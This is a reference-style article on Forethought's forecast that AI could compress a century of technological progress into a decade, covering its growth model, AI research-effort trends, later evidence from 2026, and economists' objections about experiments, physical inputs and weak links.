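# "A century in a decade": Forethought's claim that AI could compress technological progress

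## What the claim says and where it came from

"A century in a decade" is the forecast that, soon after AI systems match the research effort of all human scientists and engineers, about a hundred years of technological progress at the past century's average pace would probably occur within ten years. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued for it at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses the phrase as a chapter title.

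MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and a founding figure of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. He now works with Moorhouse at Forethought (2025), which describes itself as a research nonprofit "exploring how to navigate explosive AI progress". Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) later argued in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a rich future could be a moral catastrophe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with a podcast, MacAskill recalled that he used to be sceptical because the rate of progress had been very stable for a hundred years and he expected broad trends like that to continue. He now trusts arguments about the mechanisms behind a trend more than the trend itself. He also admitted that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his present views.

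MacAskill and Moorhouse use the forecast to argue against the view that everything about advanced AI depends on alignment, that is, on whether the systems act as their makers intend. They argue that a century of inventions in ten years would also bring a century's worth of political and moral problems, and that aligned AI would not be able to deal with all of them in time.

### The century after 1925

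To convey the speed, Forethought asks the reader to imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. The examples include penicillin, radar, the transistor and the internet, as well as game theory, decolonisation, fascism and second-wave feminism. On this compressed timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb is tested around 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a single year.

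MacAskill and Moorhouse dwell most on the nuclear examples. In their compressed timeline, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, the American course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

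The difficulty comes from what Forethought calls asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and learning do not. If every process sped up by the same factor, only the dates would change. Institutions lag too, because many of them run on fixed schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

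The thought experiment also works if people slow down instead of technology speeding up. In this version, technology changes from 1925 to 2025 exactly as it did, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. Presidents, regulators and voters face the same inventions with a tenth of the time to think about them.

The second version, with 200 days from fission to a working bomb, is the fairer illustration because faster research shortens the gap between one invention and the next. Those 200 days are all the time anyone would have had to see the weapon coming and negotiate about it. Faster research would not obviously have shortened the missile crisis to 31 hours, since it took thirteen days largely because people needed that long to argue, send letters and wait for replies.

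MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that the fast decade would be harder to handle than a slow century, but not that it would be worse. Speaking for himself, MacAskill went further and told 80,000 Hours that he expects the pace to be too fast and recommends slowing it down. He thought economic growth of about 10% a year, roughly China's rate at its height, would be about right. He also thought a century might be an underestimate, and that the world could see "many centuries, or even 1,000 years in a decade". He compared that case to a medieval king having to upgrade from bows and arrows to atomic weapons about two months after learning that he descends from monkeys.

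Applied to the future, the exercise is to imagine the technology of 2125 arriving over ten years. Mathematics and computer science would advance quickly, while fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments would lag. MacAskill regards this unevenness as the most important way in which the historical analogy is misleading.

### How much progress a century is

"Technological progress" has two meanings in the argument. In the thought experiment, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the phrase broadly, for new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs "and other intellectual advances". In their calculations, they use total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists usually attribute a rise in TFP to better technology and better organisation.

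They take normal TFP growth to be 1.25% a year. Compounded over a century, that gives

1.0125^100 ≈ 3.5

so a century of progress means that the same labour and capital produce about three and a half times as much. To get there in ten years, TFP would have to grow by a little over 13% a year. The yardstick is slightly elastic: in another footnote they take the normal rate to be 1.5%, which would make a century's progress a rise of nearly 4.5-fold.

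The figure of 1.25% comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth model, which assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing by 4% a year, close to its average since 1930. They note that this cannot last, because population growth, now about 1% a year and falling, ultimately limits the supply of researchers. The 3.5-fold mark is based on a century at the old pace, so a world without advanced AI would probably not reach it by 2125.

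TFP also barely captures most of the opening list, including Gödel's theorems, human rights and the hydrogen bomb. Even within the economy, invention and measured productivity are only loosely linked. When a sector becomes very productive and people do not want much more of what it makes, it shrinks as a share of the economy, and further gains there add less to TFP. American agriculture, for example, employed a large part of the workforce in 1900 and now produces less than one percent of GDP. Entirely new products are also hard to measure, because statisticians have no earlier price to compare them with. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge both problems, the second in connection with GDP, and concede that one cannot simply average progress across fields to get TFP.

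The definition of progress matters most for mathematics. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the world could make a century of progress even with none in medicine or particle physics, provided that mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. That is plausible if progress is meant broadly, but on the TFP measure it holds only if someone turns the results into cheaper or better goods. One forecast that jessicata collected in *2025 in AI predictions*, on the forum LessWrong, is that AI will dominate human mathematicians within five years and that this "won't move the needle on technological progress", because most modern pure mathematics has no practical use. A person could accept everything MacAskill and Moorhouse expect of AI in mathematics and still deny that it amounts to a century of progress.

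### When the decade begins

The ten years start soon after human-AI parity, the point at which AI adds as much to the world's research as doubling the number of human researchers would. MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort as the research-relevant thinking that all running AI systems do, measured by the number of remote human researchers needed to do the same.

Forethought also describes parity as the point when AI systems, taken together, can do nearly all the thinking that human researchers do. This tests the range of work AI can do, whereas the first definition concerns only the quantity. A large population of systems that excelled at proofs and code could match the total output of human researchers while remaining poor at choosing what to work on. The forecast seems to need AI to pass both tests, because the calculation treats extra AI effort as though it were extra people,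 and people can move to whatever task is holding up progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect three "explosions". An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, driven at least partly by AI's own contribution to AI research. A technology explosion is a large and sustained increase in society's rate of technological progress, and the "century in a decade" claim is a forecast of one. An industrial explosion would come later, once AI and robots had replaced most human labour in physical production and the supply of workers no longer limited how fast factories could build more factories. The technology explosion alone would be enough to cause most of the challenges that concern MacAskill and Moorhouse.

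Readers have easily mistaken when the decade starts. jessicata sorted the year's AI forecasts by when they would come due, and at first listed Forethought's century of progress under 2035. A commenter asked where the date had come from, since the prediction was for the ten years after transformative AI, not after publication. jessicata replied that the invitation to imagine a century of developments "over the course of just ten years" had caused the confusion, and replaced the entry with a passage about the growth of training runs. MacAskill had also encouraged the mistake by asking listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine the technology of 2125 arriving in a decade, "so if it were now 2035".

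A footnote in the June 2025 version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that the decade in the claim is not "the coming decade from 2025". It adds that new technology might lag a few years behind the growth in AI research effort that produces it, which would delay the start of the decade. If parity came in 2032 and the lag were three years, the forecast would cover 2035 to 2045.

The forecast's second condition is a "default path", on which developers keep scaling up AI and the world reaches no joint agreement to slow them. If governments agreed to hold AI back and progress stayed ordinary, that would not count against the forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss several ways to bring about a slowdown, so they are forecasting something they would partly like to prevent.

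The paper's abstract compresses a century of technological progress into "just a few years", while its main argument compresses it into a decade or less. These timeframes are closer than they look, because the paper's conservative scenario yields more than three hundred years of progress in ten, so a single century would take only part of the decade. Forethought's confidence also varies, from "in fact likely" to "more likely than not" once it allows for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

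The versions differ on when AI will reach parity with the best human researchers. In the June 2025 text, MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity "fairly likely" within "the coming years". The text now on Forethought's website changes this to "the coming decade or two" and adds a warning that scaling alone might start to give much less impressive results. The website's wording is more consistent with the estimate of two decades that opens the discussion in both versions. The newsletter post that announced the work, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is bolder than either version: the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out". These differences don't affect the conditional claim, because even if the date of parity were known, whether 2028 or 2045, it would still be an open question whether a century of progress follows within ten years.

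### Earlier versions of the idea

The British statistician I. J. Good made the core of the argument in 1959. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would clearly follow, and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He didn't estimate when this would happen or how fast. The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from an article he published in 1965.

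Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, brought the idea closer to economics in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that there was a good chance of a "productivity explosion" by 2100, and that AI able to automate scientific and technological advancement could set it off. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Karnofsky was writing about technology as a whole, but he did not express the speed-up as a number of years of progress made in a given number of years.

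That form of the claim appeared in October 2024, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, and called this the "compressed 21st century". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

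Amodei based the number on how biology advances. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, many of which could have been made much earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. This suggested to Amodei that talent was scarcer than laboratory time, and he guessed that AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He was open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but "very skeptical" of 100 years happening in one, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. He extended the forecast to neuroscience and was less confident about economic growth, where human constraints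 matter more.

MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow Amodei's image of "a country of geniuses in a data center" and widen his forecast from biology to technology as a whole. This makes their version easier to satisfy in one respect, because fast fields can make up for slow ones. They also replace his judgement about a single science with an explicit growth model, so critics can dispute particular numbers. Their argument relies less than Good's on machines designing better machines. They give a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software with no added hardware, only about an even chance of producing accelerating progress. Their conservative scenario leaves out this loop and assumes that training runs have stopped growing by the time of parity, but AI research effort still grows fivefold every year.

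## How growing AI research effort would yield a century of progress

To make their forecast, MacAskill and Moorhouse first estimate how fast AI research effort will grow once it has caught up with human research, then put that growth into an equation economists use to relate research to technology.

### How fast AI research effort grows

The estimate starts from trends as of March 2025. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Together, these trends raised "effective training compute" more than tenfold a year. This measure counts improvements in algorithms as if they were additional computation.

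Two other trends concern inference, the running of a model after training. The cost of running a model of a given ability fell about tenfold a year. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for inference grew about 2.5-fold a year. If companies used both gains only to run more copies of the same model, the number of copies would grow by

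10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse use 25-fold a year as the growth rate of AI research effort, compared with about 4% a year for human researchers. They think 25 is too low, because developers could also use the gains to run smarter models. The figure also leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching models to use tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements add another threefold gain a year.

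The tenfold fall in running costs is the least certain of these numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it on the claim that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model. But in a footnote they calculate that, for language models, halving the cost takes a fourfold increase. In that case, ten times the effective compute would cut running costs only to about a third, and research effort would grow about eightfold a year.

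Forethought also says that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Doubling times give a more sober ratio of about 80, since at these rates AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years.

What matters for the forecast is growth after parity, for which MacAskill and Moorhouse give two scenarios:

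| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none | 2x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x | 5x |
| Inference compute | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10^7 | 10^14 |

In the conservative scenario, a shortage of electric power has already stopped training runs from growing. In the aggressive one, parity comes early, while there is still room to scale up, and AI also speeds up its own improvement.

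The paper is inconsistent about the conservative case. Its table has AI research effort growing ten million-fold in a decade, but a later summary of the argument has it growing "ten billion-fold" if compute scaling halts. The table's figure follows from its rows, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use it to calculate how much progress would result. In the later summary, they allow for slow experiments by supposing that a century of progress needs a 10,000-fold increase in effort. The table's figure exceeds that by a factor of a thousand, rather than the factor of a million implied by the later figure.

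### The software feedback loop

The aggressive scenario depends on the software feedback loop, which can easily die out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which must have saved Xerox's engineers some time designing the next copier. That was technically a feedback loop, but it had almost no effect. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the second, and the second improves the third by only half, progress slows down again. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double software performance, many times in a row.

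MacAskill and Moorhouse base their even odds on studies of several kinds of software, which suggest that returns have generally been above that threshold. They also see a lot of room for improvement, since by their rough estimate, training a language model takes about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses by adulthood.

### From research effort to technology

The equation belongs to what economists call semi-endogenous growth models, in which technology can keep advancing at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing:

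growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, measured by TFP. S is research effort, measured as the effective number of researchers, and α is a constant chosen so that the equation matches the observed rate of progress. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

λ captures "stepping on toes": when more people do research at the same time, more of them duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so that a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times faster. β captures "fishing out", the tendency for people to find the easy ideas first. At their value of 2.4, each doubling of technology cuts the growth that a given research effort produces to about a fifth.

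Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. The historical record does not separate the two effects well. Bloom and colleagues assumed a value for λ and fitted β to the data. With λ at 1, they got a β of 3.1. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent "stepping on toes" effect arises because the most able people go into research first, so each expansion lowers researchers' average ability. Copies of an AI system would not have that problem, which would put λ closer to 1.

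When the number of researchers grows steadily, technology settles into steady growth at λ/β times that rate. With researchers growing 4% a year, this gives

0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

which is the normal pace of TFP growth in the forecast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then work out what a tenfold speed-up would take. To raise the growth rate tenfold at once, S^0.75 must rise tenfold, so S itself must rise by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times. Ideas then get harder to find ten times faster than before, so to hold the new pace research effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over the decade this comes to

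21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

Assuming an overnight jump of 21.5 times simplifies the calculation. If effort instead grows smoothly, MacAskill and Moorhouse find numerically that it must roughly double every year. Solving the equation directly (this reference's own calculation) gives growth of about 2.2-fold a year if effort starts from its level before AI, and about twofold if AI has already doubled the total at parity. The total increase is between about 1,200-fold and 2,700-fold, larger than the 620-fold figure because the early years contribute little and the later ones must make up for it.

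The conservative scenario, with fivefold growth every year, is well above that threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that TFP would rise about 50-fold, the equivalent of more than 300 years at the normal pace. Direct integration with their stated parameters gives about 33-fold and 280 years (again this reference's own calculation). With Bloom and colleagues' other pair of values, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, it gives about 55-fold and 310 years. All three results exceed the hundred years that the claim requires.

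The result of this calculation depends little on exactly how much AI effort grows. If effort rose 10^5-fold in the decade instead of 10^7-fold, the world would still make about 175 years of progress. The 10^14-fold rise in the aggressive scenario would yield only about 660 years, because each further century of progress takes roughly another fifty- to hundredfold increase in effort.

The equation is more doubtful than the inputs. Bloom and colleagues fitted it to a period when research effort grew about 4% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to growth of 400% a year. Nobody has observed what happens to λ when research effort rises a million-fold in a decade. The equation also includes thinking as the only input to research, with no term for laboratories or the time experiments take.

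### Objections to the inputs

James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, criticised the inputs in 2025, and one of the paper's two authors replied. Fodor argued that the comparison with human researchers is inapt because the 25-fold figure includes every gain in AI's computing power and efficiency, while the 4% figure is based only on the number of researchers, even though they also get better computers and tools each year. This is a good objection to the "600 times faster" ratio, but it weakens the forecast less, because the 1.25% a year used to fit the equation already includes any effect of better tools on human research.

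He also argued that the trends are not independent. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would probably spend less on chips too, so it is risky to multiply the trends together and project them forward. The conservative scenario only partly addresses this, because it stops the growth of training runs but lets the other two trends continue at somewhat reduced rates. According to the equation, however, effort only has to double each year to produce a century of progress. Growth in algorithmic efficiency and inference compute could both slow to about 1.4-fold a year, and effort would still double.

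Fodor pointed out that the evidence for the software feedback loop covers four narrow fields, namely computer vision, sample efficiency in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The data for the two machine-learning fields span only ten and four years. The author who replied did not see why returns should diminish faster in broad fields than in narrow ones, but put the chance of a software-driven explosion at "maybe" 40%, a little below the paper's even odds.

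Fodor also objected that benchmark scores are weak evidence of research ability, because models train on material that contains the test questions or learn shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar problems. The author largely agreed, and added that the slowest task limits overall speed. If AI does a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, the researcher's output rises by at most 25%. He called it "plausible, though not overwhelmingly likely" that AI progress after parity would greatly accelerate technology, with growth perhaps ten times faster. The paper makes a stronger claim, calling a century in a decade "likely".

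Later results have made several of Fodor's examples out of date. He cited the disappointing GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 models as signs of a slowdown, along with a new mathematics test on which only one model scored above 5%. He also knew of no case in which a language model had significantly accelerated scientific research. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems.

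His general point about benchmarks has held up better. *Notes* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, report that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written software fixes that pass a standard benchmark's tests. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Choosing a research question is more like these messy tasks than like writing a proof that a computer can check, and parity requires AI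 to do both.

### What has happened to the inputs since

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse used an early estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months, and projected that within three to six years AI would be able to automate many cognitive tasks that take experts up to a month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold under the earlier estimate.

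The faster trend seems solid, but the individual horizons are less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Experienced forecasters have also guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

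Longer horizons bring parity closer, but we can't tell from them how fast AI research effort will grow afterwards. Pretraining loss is more direct evidence of that growth. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first and largest phase of training, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

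The jump may be partly due to catching up. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Consistent with this, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The slowdown Fodor suspected did occur in pretraining, at least at OpenAI, but not in AI progress as a whole.

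Capabilities kept improving during the stall because developers found gains elsewhere. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to models trained to reason at length before answering. The author who replied to Fodor had suggested that progress might come in overlapping waves like this, with a new source of gains taking over as an old one faded.

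MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, but more recent work suggests that algorithms contribute more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated about sixfold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders typically assumed. This supports the conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and more of the progress has to come from algorithms. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Better algorithms may therefore depend on a growing supply of chips, as Fodor's point about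 linked trends would suggest.

The most direct test of whether AI speeds up its own development comes from inside AI companies, and the results conflict. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

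Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026).

Tom Davidson's work with MacAskill supplied the paper's estimate of even odds for the feedback loop. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered the Anthropic findings and concluded that full automation of AI research was considerably closer than he had thought, but he changed his view of the loop less. More capable models had added more research labour than he expected. There had also been a twofold speed-up without a matching acceleration in computing power, which ruled out the strictest view, that chips limit everything. But he thought chips could still become the limit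 later and that the loop "could go either way". Even if the loop never accelerates, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

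## Whether experiments, equipment and institutions would hold progress back

The growth model behind the forecast has only one input, thinking. Research also takes laboratories, people to work in them, and trials that cannot start until earlier ones have finished. If these stay scarce while AI research effort grows, extra thinking adds less and less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges this and mentions pilot plants, lab equipment and human drug trials as likely sources of delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that these delays would make the forecast wrong.

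### What abundant thought can do

Part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's answer is that fast fields can make up for slow ones. That is correct, but a sector counts towards TFP growth roughly in proportion to its share of the economy. Suppose the fast fields transformed sectors worth a tenth of output while productivity elsewhere stayed the same. For the whole economy to make a century of progress in a decade, those sectors would have to make a century of progress every year, becoming about three and a half times as productive each time. They would also have to keep their share of the economy, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit in a footnote that a fast-improving sector's share can shrink, as farming's did.

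MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slow fields to speed up. AI researchers could develop theory, reanalyse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. The best example so far is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which has predicted more than 200 million of them. They estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that laboratory methods still reveal details essential to how drugs work.

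Where experiments remain necessary, AI could make each one more informative. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. People could move into laboratory work directed by AI, and robots could take over later.

Better thinking would greatly increase the number of successful drugs that trials yield, but would do much less to shorten the trials. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of human trials, 33% the second and 25% to 30% the third. Together, these rates imply that about 6% of the drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. If AI could pick only the winners, the same number of trials would yield roughly fifteen times as many successful drugs. Each drug would still spend several months in the first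 phase, up to two years in the second and one to four years in the third.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, found that when AI improves itself, growth cannot shoot up towards infinity at a finite date unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. A century of progress in a decade requires much less growth than that. If each round of new technology took two years to test, the decade would have room for five rounds, and each would have to raise productivity by 28%, about twenty years' worth of normal progress. Achieving that in every round would be hard, though it doesn't look impossible.

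MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to advantages that no human researcher has. An AI system could train for the equivalent of a million years in a branch of mathematics that is five years old, work on one problem for thousands of lifetimes, or be an expert in many sciences at once. These advantages all provide more or better thinking, so they help with a shortage of equipment only if such thinking can replace equipment.

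### The same decade under three assumptions

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, a shortage of either input eventually stops output from rising, however plentiful the other becomes. In the previous section's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows 10^7-fold in ten years, which would give about 280 years of progress if research needed only thought. The totals below, which are this reference's own calculation, assume instead that physical inputs stay fixed for the decade.

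MacAskill and Moorhouse's preferred version combines cognitive labour C with physical labour and equipment P in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas form, which has an elasticity of exactly one:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from data showing that labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development (R&D). TFP then rises about 8.5-fold, or 170 years' worth. The result is fairly robust, since the cognitive share would have to fall to about half to bring the total down to a century. The paper's allowance for physical limits, a 10,000-fold rise in cognitive effort, is still too small, because this formula requires a rise of about 80,000-fold if effort grows smoothly. The conservative scenario has a rise more than a hundred times larger than that.

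A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a less favourable version, which it credits to Phil Trammell. Researchers first take on the work they can do in parallel, until almost nothing is left for extra researchers to do except wait for experiments. Growth then rises only with the logarithm of research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

Here θ (theta) is a constant, and the units of S are chosen so that growth initially responds to extra effort as it does in the main model. By the end of the decade, TFP grows by 19.6% a year, about 13 times the footnote's normal rate of 1.5%. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this final rate with the tenfold speed-up they need, and concede that "the case no longer seems clear". That comparison is too generous, because growth climbs steadily from the normal rate and averages only seven times normal, which yields about 70 years of progress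 over the decade. The formula also leaves out "fishing out", and including it at the paper's usual value cuts the total to under 40 years.

Thought and physical inputs might also be strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5:

S = 1 / (0.7/C + 0.3/P)

If P stays at 1, research effort can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times its starting level. The decade then produces about 18 years of progress, less than double the normal pace.

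| How research combines thought and physical inputs | Ceiling on research effort | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Thought alone | none | 280 |
| Cobb-Douglas (elasticity 1) | none | 170 |
| Logarithmic | none | 70, or under 40 with fishing out |
| Strong complements (elasticity 0.5) | 3.3x | 18 |

If physical inputs stay fixed, the elasticity has to be nearly 0.9 for a decade to produce a century of progress. The growth of AI effort matters much less. When thought and physical inputs are strong complements, raising that growth from 10^7-fold to 10^14-fold, as in the aggressive scenario, adds less than a year of progress. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how far thought can replace physical inputs, and nobody has measured this for research as a whole.

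### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose earlier work supplied the type of growth model used in the forecast, doubts that the elasticity is anywhere near one. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the economy as a set of tasks that all have to be done, and assume an elasticity of 0.3 between them. Output then depends mostly on the tasks that improve slowest, the "weak links". If machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

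They also used the model to explain past growth. Since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Better machines raised TFP mainly because firms kept using them for new tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened.

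Jones and Tonetti then projected the effects of future automation, including automated research. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% by 2040 as Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and objects that even this is too slow because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The blog forecasts at least 30% growth in 2040.

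Computing is a real example of weak links. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. American growth stayed at about 2% a year over that period. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion very quickly.

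After parity, however, AI could also choose the matrix. In the history of computing, machines took over only some of the thinking, whereas the forecast begins when they can do nearly all of it. Jones and Tonetti's dates are therefore weak evidence against the forecast, because those dates depend on how quickly automation reaches that point. Their assumption about substitution is a more serious challenge, because research would still need laboratories and trials after parity. Their figure of 0.3 is an assumption, although they cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour. Their model also allows more substitution over time than 0.3 suggests, because firms can switch whole tasks from people to machines.

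### How much growth comes from research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett question whether research drives most growth. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they cite official estimates that private R&D added only 0.2 percentage points a year to American TFP growth between 1988 and 2022. They estimate that public R&D added about as much, so research accounted for about half of the 0.8% annual growth in TFP. The rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

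The forecast's equation attributes all TFP growth to research, an assumption Erdil and Barnett call "unsupported". If research drives only half of that growth and the other half continues at its usual pace, the 170 years in the Cobb-Douglas case fall to about 90 (this reference's own calculation). But Erdil and Barnett's accounting may credit research with too little, since managers and workers often learn by using things that researchers invented earlier.

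They also doubt that research is mostly thinking. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in an American occupational survey, and only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. On this view, AI will be able to do many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a scientist's. Epoch AI reports an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If research were similar, the decade in the example would yield about 35 years of progress.

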